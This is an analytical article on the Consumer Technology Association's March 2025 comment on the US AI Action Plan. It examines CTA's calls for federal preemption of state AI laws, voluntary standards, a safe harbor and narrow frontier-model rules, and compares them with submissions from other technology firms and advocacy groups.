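# The Consumer Technology Association's March 2025 comment on the US AI Action Plan

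## The White House request and the association that answered it

On 14 March 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), the American trade group that runs the CES electronics show in Las Vegas, sent the White House a 14-page comment on national artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The Trump administration was preparing an "AI Action Plan" and had invited suggestions from the public. About ten thousand other people and organizations also responded. In *Comments of the Consumer Technology Association*, CTA asked for one federal AI policy that overrides state laws, voluntary standards instead of mandates, and help with infrastructure and data. (CTA is separate from CTIA, which represents the wireless industry.)

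### The order and the request

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers on science, on AI and crypto, and on national security 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to submit an action plan for achieving this. He also told them to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy.

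On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which drafted the plan, asked for ideas in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), allowed each person or institution one reply of up to 15 pages, due by 15 March. OSTP suggested about twenty topics, including chips, data centers, energy, open-source development, cybersecurity, regulation, intellectual property, procurement and export controls. It also listed education and workforce, but CTA's March comment has no section on them. CTA presented its workforce agenda in a second comment, dated 29 May 2025, and accounts of the March document sometimes mix the two.

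OSTP's request for comment favored less regulation. The plan was meant partly to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private companies, and the notice said Biden's order had hampered them in this way. The White House's accompanying announcement, *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), called the plan a first step in securing American AI dominance. CTA, a trade group that wanted less regulation, was therefore able to begin its comment by agreeing with OSTP.

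In April 2025 the government published the replies online. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, ran the consultation for OSTP. Its collection, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 submissions. Staff had already removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the request, so the number received was higher. The total counts each submission once, whether it is a two-line email from a citizen or a 14-page brief from a trade association.

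### What a comment and a plan can do

Neither the request nor the association's comment is binding. When a federal agency writes a regulation, it must normally publish a draft, take comments and answer the significant ones. A request for information carries no such duty. OSTP promised only to take the comments "into consideration", and the notice added that the government could not turn a reply into a binding contract. Respondents also had to let officials reuse their words without attribution, and most ideas probably appeared more than once among the 10,068 replies. A lobby group's influence on the plan is therefore hard to trace.

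The action plan has more practical weight because it sets out what the President wants from agencies, but it is still a statement of policy. Trump's order includes a disclaimer that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government. Agencies can carry out a plan only with powers and money that Congress has already given them. They can, for example, rewrite their own guidance or change how they buy software, but they cannot use a plan to strike down a California or Colorado law.

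That requires preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state rules by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so through a regulation that rests on a statute. How much state law a statute displaces depends on how Congress writes it. For example, California has a "bot disclosure" law that, in CTA's summary, forbids companies to use undeclared bots to interact with people in the state. If Congress required bots to identify themselves only when giving medical advice, the wording of the federal statute would determine whether California could still enforce its broader rule.

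- Under a full override, California's law would fall. A shop in Los Angeles could let an undeclared bot sell shoes, because federal law would be the only law on the subject and it covers medical advice alone.
- Under floor preemption, the federal rule would be a minimum. Medical bots would have to identify themselves in all fifty states, and California could go on requiring the shoe-selling bot to do so as well.

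Most of the argument over "federal preemption" is about whether federal law should override state laws entirely or set a floor that states can exceed. A company that wants one set of rules for the whole country needs the full override, while a state that thinks Congress has done too little can keep its own protections only under a floor. CTA's staff understood that an action plan could not establish either by itself, and they wrote in March 2025 that Congress would ideally enact the plan "through statute".

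### The association

CTA told the White House that it had over 1,200 member companies, including manufacturers, distributors, developers and retailers, and that 80 percent of them were startups or small and mid-sized companies. The figure matters because CTA's case against state laws relies heavily on the argument that small firms cannot afford to comply with fifty sets of rules. But the figure counts each member equally, so a startup with five employees counts as much as Amazon, and it does not show who funds the association or decides its positions. CTA has also used the figure loosely. In 2023 and 2024 it described the 80 percent as small businesses and startups, and by 2025 it had added mid-sized firms to the category without changing the percentage.

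The remaining fifth includes some of the largest companies in the world. *Tech lobby uses glitzy electronics show to woo key House policymakers* (2024), an investigation by the University of Maryland's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as CTA members. To show the White House what its members were doing with AI, CTA used two examples, Google and Microsoft. This doesn't make the small-firm argument wrong, and compliance costs may well hurt a startup more than they hurt Google. But the large firms would also benefit from a single national rule, and they build many of the AI systems that state legislators have in mind.

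CES is CTA's best-known activity, and it also gives the association access to members of Congress and their staff. CTA's then president told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that that year's show drew more than 142,000 attendees and over 4,500 exhibitors (Fabrizio (2025), in *Testimony of Kinsey Fabrizio*). CTA pays for some congressional staff to travel to the show each January. The Howard Center counted about 400 such trips by House staffers between 2012 and 2023, and around 34 by members of the House. In 2024 CTA brought at least 42 staffers, half of whom worked for the House Energy and Commerce Committee or for lawmakers who sit on it. That committee handles much of the technology legislation in the House.

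The trips are legal. After a lobbying scandal in 2006, Congress restricted travel paid for by lobbying organizations but left an exception for a day of programming with up to two nights of lodging, which CTA uses. Gary Shapiro, then CTA's chief executive, called the law "extremely restrictive" and said that it keeps lawmakers from learning about new technology. A former Republican committee staffer who had attended several times told the Howard Center that the panels' organizers were "presenting a viewpoint" and that nobody should mistake the event for an academic exercise. The travel records are good evidence of access, but they cannot show that a trip changed a bill.

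CTA also gives money to campaigns through its political action committee, an election fund separate from its lobbying spending. The committee spent $345,647 in the 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Consumer Technology Association Pac*.

CTA also writes technical standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that oversees voluntary standards in the United States, has accredited CTA, which has published more than 100 standards. By late 2023, eight of them concerned AI, including one on how to find and manage bias in health-care systems. These voluntary standards set out good practice, and companies can choose whether to follow them. Writing standards gives CTA technical knowledge that many lobby groups lack. It also gives CTA a stake in whether the government decides that standards can replace regulation. In March 2025, CTA listed five AI standards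 for the White House to recognize, and the first two were its own.

### CTA's position before 2025

CTA developed its case for preemption in privacy law before applying it to AI. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and other states followed. In November 2023 the Senate invited Shapiro to a closed-door forum on AI, privacy and liability. There, in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*, Shapiro (2023) asked for a federal privacy law that preempts state laws. He explicitly rejected a federal floor, arguing that a law that "merely sets one standard" and lets states add requirements would confuse consumers and developers. He cited an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that going without a federal law would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, and he warned of different laws in all 50 states. Eight months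 later CTA counted 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws, which gave his warning some basis, though laws in all 50 were still a forecast.

On AI, CTA first backed voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets no binding rules for industry, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides the work of finding and handling an AI system's risks into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In a letter to two senators that June, CTA (2023) supported NIST's "voluntary, flexible, risk-based approach".

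CTA went further on 13 September 2023, when it announced a National AI Policy Framework, a proposal for what Congress should enact (CTA, 2023). The association's later citations date the document itself to October. According to CTA's handout on the proposal, *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*, the law would require developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which put them to use, to adopt governance frameworks with procedures to map, measure, manage and govern risks. Companies with "high-risk" systems would take on further obligations. In exchange, the law would expressly preempt all state and local regulation of AI.

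Shapiro described the same bargain to the Senate. He wrote that the proposal contained "generally applicable AI governance requirements" and a safe harbor, which would legally protect any company that certified its compliance with an accepted standard such as NIST's. A few months later, CTA wrote in its *Comments on National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information* (2024) that its framework called for all companies developing AI to adopt NIST's method. Even businesses that only use AI systems for high-risk purposes "will be required" to reduce certain risks, it wrote.

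These documents also use the word "voluntary" throughout, and the handout uses it a few lines above "would require". The two can be reconciled if NIST's guidance would remain voluntary while Congress would require companies to have some risk program and give them wide latitude over its design. By its own description, then, CTA once proposed mandatory risk governance.

During 2024 the association pushed harder for federal preemption of state AI laws. In April CTA (2024) called on Congress to pass "appropriate, effective, and preemptive national rules for AI", and noted that surveys showed Americans wanted AI regulation. In May, as legislators in California, Colorado and Connecticut took up AI bills, CTA (2024) welcomed the risk-based approach of a Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. In July CTA (2024) urged the Justice Department to encourage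 states to defer to federal policy on AI, and cited privacy law as the mistake to avoid.

By then, CTA had begun to soften the other half. Writing to the Senate Commerce Committee on 31 July 2024, CTA (2024) endorsed heightened requirements for high-risk uses of AI, but wanted a "light-touch baseline of voluntary risk management best practices" for everything else. CTA presented this as consistent with its 2023 framework, but a voluntary baseline is hard to reconcile with governance requirements that apply generally.

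By March 2025, CTA had dropped the general requirement. It still cited its 2023 framework and asked the White House to incorporate the framework's principles. It repeated, almost word for word, Shapiro's 2023 line that the framework gives businesses flexibility to adopt risk measures suited to their own systems, but left out his next point, that the framework contains requirements. CTA now said that NIST's method was valuable "because" it is not binding, and that the government should consider new regulation only where "absolutely necessary". It accepted narrow requirements for the most advanced models if they reach capabilities that bear on national security. It also kept the safe harbor, although it is less clear what liability this would protect companies from without a general requirement.

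Part of the change may be due to the documents' different purposes. The 2023 framework was a blueprint for an act of Congress, whereas an action plan cannot impose duties on private companies. This does not fully explain the change, because CTA asked for the plan to become a statute and could have asked for the statute to include its old requirement. The new administration seems more likely to explain most of the shift, though the July 2024 letter shows that CTA was already moving in this direction while Biden was in office.

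CTA kept its position on preemption but changed the wording. The 2023 proposal would have displaced "all" state and local AI regulation, while in March 2025 CTA asked for a statute that would preempt "conflicting or inconsistent" state laws. Read literally, the newer phrase is narrower and could leave in place a state rule on a matter that federal law does not address. CTA probably did not intend this concession, since it said in the same comment that national policy should remove any need for states to govern AI.

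## What the Consumer Technology Association asked for

CTA began by describing the strength of the American AI industry, citing a Stanford ranking that put the United States first among 36 countries in AI development. It also cited a 2023 study led by Harvard Business School in which consultants who used AI produced 40 percent higher-quality work on 18 tasks. CTA argued that private companies had built the American lead and that the action plan should help them keep it by limiting regulation. It said Biden-era mandates and reporting requirements had "slowed innovation and growth".

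The ranking somewhat weakens that complaint, because the United States still came first when Stanford published it in November 2024, after Biden's AI order had been in force for a year. CTA could answer that earlier investment produced the lead and that the harm from regulation would show up later. That may be right, but the ranking doesn't provide evidence for it.

### State laws

Between 1 January and 7 March 2025, legislators in 47 states introduced 781 bills involving AI. CTA used this count to argue that a "patchwork" of state rules was forming. It named four enacted state laws: Utah's AI policy act, Colorado's AI act, and two California laws on AI transparency and training data. A Virginia bill on high-risk AI was awaiting the governor's signature. State privacy laws already covered some automated decisions.

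CTA argued that startups, unlike large companies, often can't pay lawyers to keep up with state-by-state regulation, so they would divert money and attention from their products, and foreign competitors would gain. Michael Petricone, CTA's senior vice president of government affairs, told The Hill that such regulation was a "compliance nightmare". National guardrails, by contrast, would increase consumer trust and let companies build for one market. CTA therefore wanted Congress to enact the plan as a statute that preempts state law. In the meantime, it asked the White House to have agencies clarify how existing law applies to AI, and to reestablish a center of technical expertise to advise them.

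The figure of 781 came from *The RAISE Act* (2025), a newsletter by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients. MultiState's totals are broad and include bills that set up study committees, fund AI education or create regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules), which CTA itself recommended. Most bills also fail. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), a review from that November, reports that states had enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI bills introduced during the year. Of those 136 laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes, and only 26 put specific duties on private developers or deployers. Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that CTA had listed as pending.

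Narrower definitions give much smaller totals. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private AI development or use. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) counts 260 measures, 22 of which had passed by late June. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, cited a tracker of generally applicable bills that cover only the private sector, which listed 56 bills, six of them passed.

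CTA's number is still useful as an early warning. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* shows fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and 635 in 2024, so legislators exceeded the 2024 total in about nine weeks. Companies have to watch bills that might pass, and one California law can affect any firm that sells there, wherever it is based. Twenty-six laws with new duties in a single year could also trouble a firm that has no lawyer, although few firms would be subject to all of them, because they cover activities as different as offering therapy chatbots, setting rents and running public utilities. According to *A Single Federal Standard Is Essential for America's AI Leadership*, Shapiro later put the 2025 totals at more than 1,200 bills introduced and over 100 enacted.

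CTA did not estimate the cost of compliance, even for a typical startup, and gave no example of a member that had dropped a product or avoided a state. The omission is partly understandable, because in March 2025 the main duties in Colorado's act were not due to take effect until February 2026. The argument also does not depend on a precise number, since a company with five employees has to read the same statute as one with fifty thousand and has far less money to spend on compliance.

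States can reduce that burden themselves. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) excused many deployers with fewer than fifty full-time employees from running a risk-management program, completing impact assessments and publishing a statement about their systems. To qualify, a small firm had to use the system as its developer intended, not train it on the firm's own data, and give consumers any impact assessment that the developer supplied. CTA could fairly object that the exemption did nothing for startups that build AI, and that even excused firms had to explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal. CTA proposed that any new obligation take account of a company's size, revenue, age and number of users, but it didn't mention that Colorado had already done part of this.

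A harder problem for CTA is what would replace the state laws. It asked for a "clear federal framework", but most of what it described was voluntary. If Congress displaced Colorado's duties and enacted no others, a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system would lose the right to an explanation and get nothing specific in return. CTA would answer that discrimination and consumer-protection laws apply whether or not a company uses AI, which is why it wanted agencies to clarify them. Those laws can punish some of the same harms, but an applicant who never learns why a system rejected her may not know she has a claim.

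### Standards first, regulation last

CTA wanted the federal government to start with self-regulation or established industry standards. If a risk remained, agencies could explore it in a sandbox. CTA wanted them to write a regulation only if no other option would work, and only after a "vigorous cost-benefit analysis based on a robust public record". It said any rule should address a specific use and a concrete harm, and should be based on a system's results rather than its technical inputs.

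There is a good argument for regulating uses of AI rather than models. The same language model can draft a wedding toast or rank job applicants, and only the second use can deprive someone of a livelihood. A rule on the model would burden both uses, while a rule on hiring would not affect toasts. CTA could also point to precedent from Trump's first administration, when the White House budget office told agencies in November 2020 to avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI "to an impossibly high standard".

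CTA did not apply the same test to preemption. It offered no analysis of the costs or benefits of removing state protections. CTA might reply that a 14-page letter can't include the analysis expected in a formal rulemaking, and that whoever wants to impose a duty should have to justify it. But some of the state laws had already been enacted, so CTA was asking for a change.

CTA also wanted to exempt businesses in sectors with their own regulators, such as health care, finance and car manufacturing, from any new obligations. Two regulators can give a hospital conflicting instructions about the same diagnostic tool, which the hospital then has to pay to resolve. But CTA's wording would exempt the whole business, whether or not its regulator has any rule on the AI system in question. Colorado's exemption for banks was narrower. A bank qualified if its regulator's rules on high-risk AI were roughly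 as strict as the state's, or stricter, and required regular audits for discrimination. CTA could object that lawyers would argue for years over what counts as equivalent. Its simpler exemption would avoid that argument but leave some systems with no specific oversight.

Two of the five standards CTA listed are its own, one on developing trustworthy AI and one on disclosing information about AI systems, which raises a question of self-interest. The other three came from international standards bodies and the IEEE, an engineering association. In its May comment, CTA again presented its own two as models for AI governance. A trade group that writes standards for its members and then asks the government to prefer standards to regulation gains influence over how strict the rules are. In its defense, the engineers who build a technology often know best how to test it, and CTA works under ANSI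 accreditation. When it asked for legal protection for companies that follow a standard, it cited NIST's framework and ISO 42001 as examples, not its own standards.

### A safe harbor borrowed from Colorado

CTA wanted a safe harbor to protect any company that had "self-certified or obtained a third-party certification of compliance" with an accepted standard for managing AI risk. One of its two examples was ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. A safe harbor gives companies a reason to adopt a voluntary standard. It also lets them know in advance what will count as responsible conduct, instead of finding out from a court after something has gone wrong.

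For support, CTA cited Colorado's AI act and the pending Virginia bill, which would have presumed that a system conforming to NIST's framework complied with the law. CTA had listed the Colorado act among burdensome state laws three pages earlier, but here it was endorsing a single clause. It cited only part of that clause, which gives companies an affirmative defense that a defendant must prove and attaches conditions that are missing from CTA's version.

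| | Colorado's 2024 act | CTA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | NIST's framework and ISO 42001 together, an equivalent, or one the attorney general names | Any accepted standard, such as NIST's framework or ISO 42001 |
| Proof | The company must demonstrate compliance to the attorney general | Self-certification or a third party's certificate |
| Correcting the violation | The company must have found it and cured it | No condition stated |
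| Claims covered | Enforcement by the attorney general only | Not specified |

Suppose tenant-screening software unlawfully rejects applicants of one ethnic group. In Colorado, the company that sold it could have used the defense only if it had found the problem through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, had fixed it, and could show that it otherwise followed the standards. Under CTA's wording, a certificate might be enough, even one the company had signed itself. CTA left the details open, and Congress could add Colorado's conditions to a federal version.

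Self-certification is also in tension with CTA's praise for NIST's framework, which CTA valued because organizations can adopt its "key elements" in whatever way suits them. If each company chooses its own elements, an outsider can't easily tell whether a claim of compliance is true. CTA could answer that regulators can already punish a company for lying about its compliance, since that is a deceptive practice, and that small firms can't afford outside auditors. The threat of punishment would deter lies, but not mistaken claims by companies that sincerely believe they have done enough.

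In another comment to OSTP in October 2025, CTA gave more detail on how the federal protection would work. It wrote that companies that align with NIST's AI and cybersecurity frameworks "should be deemed compliant for AI governance purposes", and that liability rules should include a safe harbor or an affirmative defense. But it also listed the NIST framework among outdated policies that the administration should revise, partly because state bills increasingly used it as a baseline.

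Colorado's defense never came into use because the state never implemented the 2024 act, as Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, noted in *A view from DC* (2026). Legislators replaced the act in May 2026. The official summary of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), includes no defense based on standards. Until 2030, the attorney general must instead give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing.

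### The most advanced models

CTA accepted that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, might need binding rules. It asked the government to first fund research on measuring what these models can do in areas related to national security. It then wanted the administration to develop "narrowly tailored requirements" for models that reach such capabilities, and to work with standards organizations and international bodies on security protocols that match the American approach. CTA didn't say which capabilities it had in mind, who would measure them, or what a company would have to do once its model had them.

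CTA wanted the administration to oppose "excessive restrictions" by foreign governments, such as a requirement to test AI models before release. It said the administration should begin by warning European governments against overreach in carrying out the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

These positions are in tension. A government can't apply a rule only to models with dangerous capabilities unless someone finds out which models have them, and the safest time to find out is before release. CTA might reply that it objected to mandates, and that companies can run these tests voluntarily. Its May comment supports this reading, since it called for uniform but voluntary benchmarks for safety, security and performance. But a company that skipped the voluntary tests could release a model without anyone learning that the requirements should apply to it.

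By October, CTA had changed its position, writing that any mandatory testing before release "should be done by the country where a company is based". This removes the contradiction, because Washington could require tests of American models while objecting to European tests. It would also spare American companies from taking the same test in many countries. But applied evenly, the principle would leave the testing of Chinese models to China, which few officials in Washington would accept.

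### Infrastructure, data, vehicles and trade

CTA asked the administration to establish that developers may train on publicly available copyrighted material. It relied on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of a work without the owner's permission, and on exceptions for text and data mining. Rights holders could opt out, which was a concession because fair use doesn't depend on the owner's consent. CTA presented the opt-out as a way to protect creators without long and unpredictable negotiations. A photographer would still have to find out that developers might use her pictures and then object. The White House can't settle the question by itself, because courts decide what counts as fair use unless Congress changes the law.

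CTA also wanted the government to build large datasets that American businesses could use for training, extending the work of data.gov, the federal open-data site. Small firms would benefit most, because they can't collect or license data on the scale that Google or Microsoft can. CTA wanted publicly available scientific papers included too, to speed up research.

CTA wanted the two federal agencies responsible for vehicle and truck safety to claim exclusive authority to test, approve and oversee automated driving systems, and to enforce binding federal standards. It expected this to make roads safer and improve mobility for elderly, blind and disabled people. CTA was therefore willing to accept mandatory rules when they were federal and replaced state rules. Unlike most software, cars have had federal safety standards for decades, so CTA was asking the agencies to extend an existing system.

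CTA wanted the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to have more power to choose routes and grant permits for interstate transmission lines in the national interest, so that data centers could get electricity sooner. It also wanted federal policy to stop states from adopting "discriminatory" measures that burden data centers disproportionately, but gave no example. CTA suggested changing Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure by removing the provisions for leasing federal land to data-center builders, which it called an "unworkable national industrial policy". It wanted to keep the parts that simplified procedures and encouraged private investment.

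Some requests went against the administration's inclinations. CTA asked it to use tariff negotiations to lower trade barriers, and to avoid tariffs that raise prices for consumers. CTA supported export controls that keep critical technology from adversaries, but wanted the government to coordinate them with allies and to give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, enough money and modern tools. It also wanted American companies to be free to use data centers abroad that meet reasonable security standards.

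CTA also defended ENERGY STAR, the government's voluntary label for efficient appliances and electronics, and asked that the Environmental Protection Agency continue to run it. Shapiro had written to the agency's head about the program three days earlier. CTA saw ENERGY STAR as proof that voluntary guidelines can work. The comparison with AI is limited, because shoppers can see an efficiency label and save money on electricity, while people usually can't choose the AI system that turns them down for a loan.

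### The workforce agenda in the second comment

The March comment has no workforce section. CTA cited the study of consultants as evidence that AI makes people more productive and noted that existing laws may cover AI in hiring, but it proposed nothing on training, displaced workers or immigration. CTA's 2025 policy agenda, however, included reforms to favor high-skilled immigrants.

CTA made its workforce proposals in the May comment, which answered a separate OSTP request about a national strategic plan for AI research and development. Much of that nine-page comment is technical. CTA asked for research on dividing AI work between cloud servers and people's own devices, on protecting the weights of advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work), and on standards for how AI agents communicate. It repeated its request for open data but did not ask for preemption.

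CTA devoted one section to what it called the "skills gap", the shortage of workers with the training that employers need. It recommended four things:

- apprenticeships and other practical routes into technical jobs
- AI-focused university degrees, along with online courses and certificates
- more science and engineering education and workforce training
- better access to visas, and "common sense immigration reform"

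CTA supported the last point by arguing that talented people who can't come to the United States will go elsewhere. It named seven companies, including Amazon and NVIDIA, as examples of what immigrants and their close descendants had helped to build.

CTA's evidence for the skills gap was thin. It reported strong demand for skills in data analytics, engineering, software development and cloud computing, but based this on a survey of its own members from October 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. By May 2025, AI could write a good deal of code, so employers' needs may have changed. CTA also focused mainly on filling worker shortages, and proposed nothing for people who lose their jobs to AI. It could reply that a research plan is the place to discuss researchers and engineers, and that training helps displaced workers too.

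The May comment did not specify a number of visas or a visa category. In October, CTA asked OSTP to recommend that the rules for O-1, EB-1 and EB-2 visas, which cover people of extraordinary or exceptional ability, explicitly include experts in AI, robotics and quantum computing. It also wanted federal training grants to favor quick credentials and digital literacy, so that existing workers could "adapt and thrive" alongside AI.

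## Where other commenters agreed and where they differed

Technology companies and other trade groups made many of the same requests as CTA. CTIA (2025), the wireless association, and TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, wanted the federal government to override at least some state AI laws. So did the AI developers OpenAI (Lehane, 2025) and Google (*Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology*, 2025). Anthropic (2025), another AI developer, did not raise the subject. Neither did the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties nonprofit that wanted more oversight of AI than CTA did.

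| Submission | State AI laws | Training on copyrighted work | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTA | Preempt conflicting or inconsistent laws | Fair use, with an opt-out | Keep them and coordinate with allies |
| CTIA | Preempt expressly | Not raised | Not raised |
| TechNet | Pause laws on developing frontier models until national standards exist | Fair use | Not raised |
| OpenAI (Lehane) | Preempt frontier-security rules for companies in a voluntary program | Fair use, and no opt-out | Keep the ban on China, ease limits elsewhere |
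| Google | Preempt laws that affect frontier models | Fair use | Reduce the burden on cloud companies |
| Anthropic | Not raised | Not raised | Tighten |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Not raised | Not raised | Exempt open models |

Some submissions share wording as well as positions. CTA and TechNet both asked for research "to improve the measurement of frontier model capabilities" and for "narrowly tailored requirements" on such models. CTA and Google both wanted the government to "adequately resource and modernize the Bureau of Industry and Security". TechNet and OpenAI described their proposed "AI Economic Zones" in almost identical sentences. Trade groups often borrow language from their members, and Google belongs to CTA, so the overlap is not improper. But the same request in several submissions may reflect one company's idea, and officials should not count those submissions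 as independent support.

The IAPP analyzed 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, academics, professional associations and state and local governments. Individuals sent most of the other comments. It found that some organizations put innovation first, while others wanted stronger federal guardrails. Many asked for AI education, more energy and data centers, and cooperation between government and industry, and a significant number supported NIST's risk framework. The IAPP gave few counts and said little about how it sorted the comments. It also did not report how many organizations supported CTA's main request, preempting state AI laws.

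### State laws

The commenters who wanted preemption differed on how far it should go. CTIA made the broadest request, asking Congress to "expressly" preempt state AI laws. Google focused on laws that affect frontier models. TechNet proposed a moratorium on state legislation about developing frontier models until the country adopted national standards. The proposal would have left states some room to regulate high-risk consumer uses where no existing rule applied.

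OpenAI's Lehane proposed that companies joining a voluntary partnership with the federal government get protection in return from state rules on frontier-model security. His only example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed. But he also described the partnership as relief from the 781 state bills that CTA had cited, which covered far more than frontier models. He acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could preempt state law.

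These differences would affect, for example, a state law requiring employers to explain why an AI system had rejected a job applicant. CTIA's version of preemption would override such a law, and CTA's probably would too. The narrower versions from Google and OpenAI would probably leave it in place, because it regulates how an employer uses AI, not how a developer builds a frontier model. Under TechNet's approach, the state might first have to show that existing discrimination law left a gap.

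The narrower versions would also do little for the small companies in CTA's argument, since few of them build frontier models. Many more buy or adapt AI systems, and the state laws that affect them mostly cover uses such as hiring or lending. This may be why CTA, which represents retailers and device makers as well as developers, asked for more than Google did.

Two business groups with members across the economy focused more on what federal law should contain. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, wanted federal legislation with "strong preemption" that would also protect consumers, according to a comparison of submissions in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. That is closer to the bargain CTA offered in 2023 than to its March 2025 position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) pointed to its 2023 proposal to inventory existing laws and identify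 gaps for risk-based rules to fill.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) did not address preemption, so its comment does not show whether it agreed with CTA on that issue. Both groups cited a 2020 memo from the White House budget office, but CTA quoted its warning against excessive precaution, while CDT emphasized its instruction to assess risks to privacy, civil rights and safety. CDT wanted agencies to adapt their regulations to AI where necessary and the Federal Trade Commission to pursue companies that sell AI systems unfit for their purpose.

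Opponents of preemption made their case more directly elsewhere. They argue first that states are acting because existing law is inadequate and Congress has not fixed it. A later Just Security article cited nearly 100 measures in 38 states as evidence that legislators had rejected the industry's claim that existing law was enough. According to the article, the industry lost that argument in the states and then asked Congress to override them.

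The number of measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because state AI laws cover many subjects. Almost half of those that MultiState counted in 2025 dealt with deepfakes, and a legislator who votes to ban deepfakes in elections may still think employment law can handle AI. Still, the laws show that legislators found particular gaps, and a federal statute that preempted all these laws would have to fill each gap or leave it open.

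CTIA gave a good example of existing law working. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission clarified that a law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also covers AI-generated voices, so regulators could act against AI robocalls without a new statute. CTIA opposed the commission's later proposal for special disclosure rules on AI calls, which it considered redundant. But the robocall law worked because Congress happened to choose words that fit the new technology, and other statutes may not fit it as well.

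The opponents also argue that a weak federal law could leave people with less protection than they have now. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the largest technology companies want "a more permissive legal environment" as well as clarity. TechNet's moratorium illustrates the risk because it would end only when national standards were in place. If Congress failed to agree on any, the moratorium could last indefinitely. Companies content with the moratorium would also have less reason to help Congress agree.

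The industry has a serious argument for national rules. TechNet noted that many AI companies operate across state lines, while state bills define AI differently and require different disclosures. A company may find it simplest to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, which would let California's legislature make policy for people in Ohio who can't vote in California. National rules would avoid this, but they could also weaken protection, depending on what Congress puts in them. The industry submissions were much less specific about what national rules should contain than about the laws the industry wanted removed.

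### What state laws cost

CTA, CTIA, TechNet, OpenAI and Google all complained about a patchwork of state laws without estimating what it costs. In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035.

The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Anyone making this kind of projection has to guess which laws states would pass over ten years, how much those laws would slow the use of AI or raise its price, and what Congress would enact instead. Small changes in these guesses can add up to a large difference by 2035. CCIA also has an interest in the result, which is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

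Even if the figure is right, it measures savings to the federal government, whereas CTA was complaining about startups' legal bills. It also wouldn't capture what a tenant or job applicant loses when a state protection disappears.

CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, close to MultiState's totals of 1,136 and 136. The similar totals suggest that the counts are sound, but they are a poor measure of a company's costs, which depend mainly on how many of the 26 laws with specific duties apply to it.

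The evidence on small firms is also limited. In an October 2025 comment on a different White House request, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote that many small businesses can't afford the cost of complying with AI laws. In its March letter, however, it reported that the share of small businesses using generative AI had almost doubled to 40 percent between 2023 and 2024. States introduced hundreds of AI bills during that period, so the bills alone evidently did not stop small firms from adopting AI. Few major AI laws had taken effect by then, so the increase isn't evidence of what happens once they do.

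Better data could settle much of this. Researchers would need to know what companies of different sizes spent on lawyers, audits and paperwork before and after a state law took effect, and whether any withdrew a product from that state. They would then have to subtract the cost of complying with a single federal rule, which companies would still have to pay after preemption. Colorado's exemption for firms with fewer than fifty employees would have let researchers compare companies just above and just below the limit, but the state replaced the law before it took effect.

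The benefits need measuring too. If a state gives people the right to appeal an AI decision, it could record how many appeal and how often the company changes its decision. A law that costs each company $20,000 a year might be worthwhile if it regularly corrects wrongful rejections, but not if nobody appeals.

### Frontier models

The developers agreed that the federal government should learn more about the most capable models, but disagreed about whether it should be able to require companies to share information. Lehane proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership run by the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested models by agreement with developers. Companies would share information about capabilities and risks in return for classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state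 rules.

Google also favored voluntary evaluations and wanted the government to concentrate on areas where it has special expertise, such as nuclear weapons and cybersecurity. It said each developer's home government should carry out any national security testing and other countries should accept the results. CTA adopted a similar position on mandatory testing seven months later.

Anthropic was more willing than the CTA to accept mandatory testing. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, hire experts and develop tests for national security risks. If those tests produced evidence of critical risks, it thought developers, including itself, "should be required" to test their systems.

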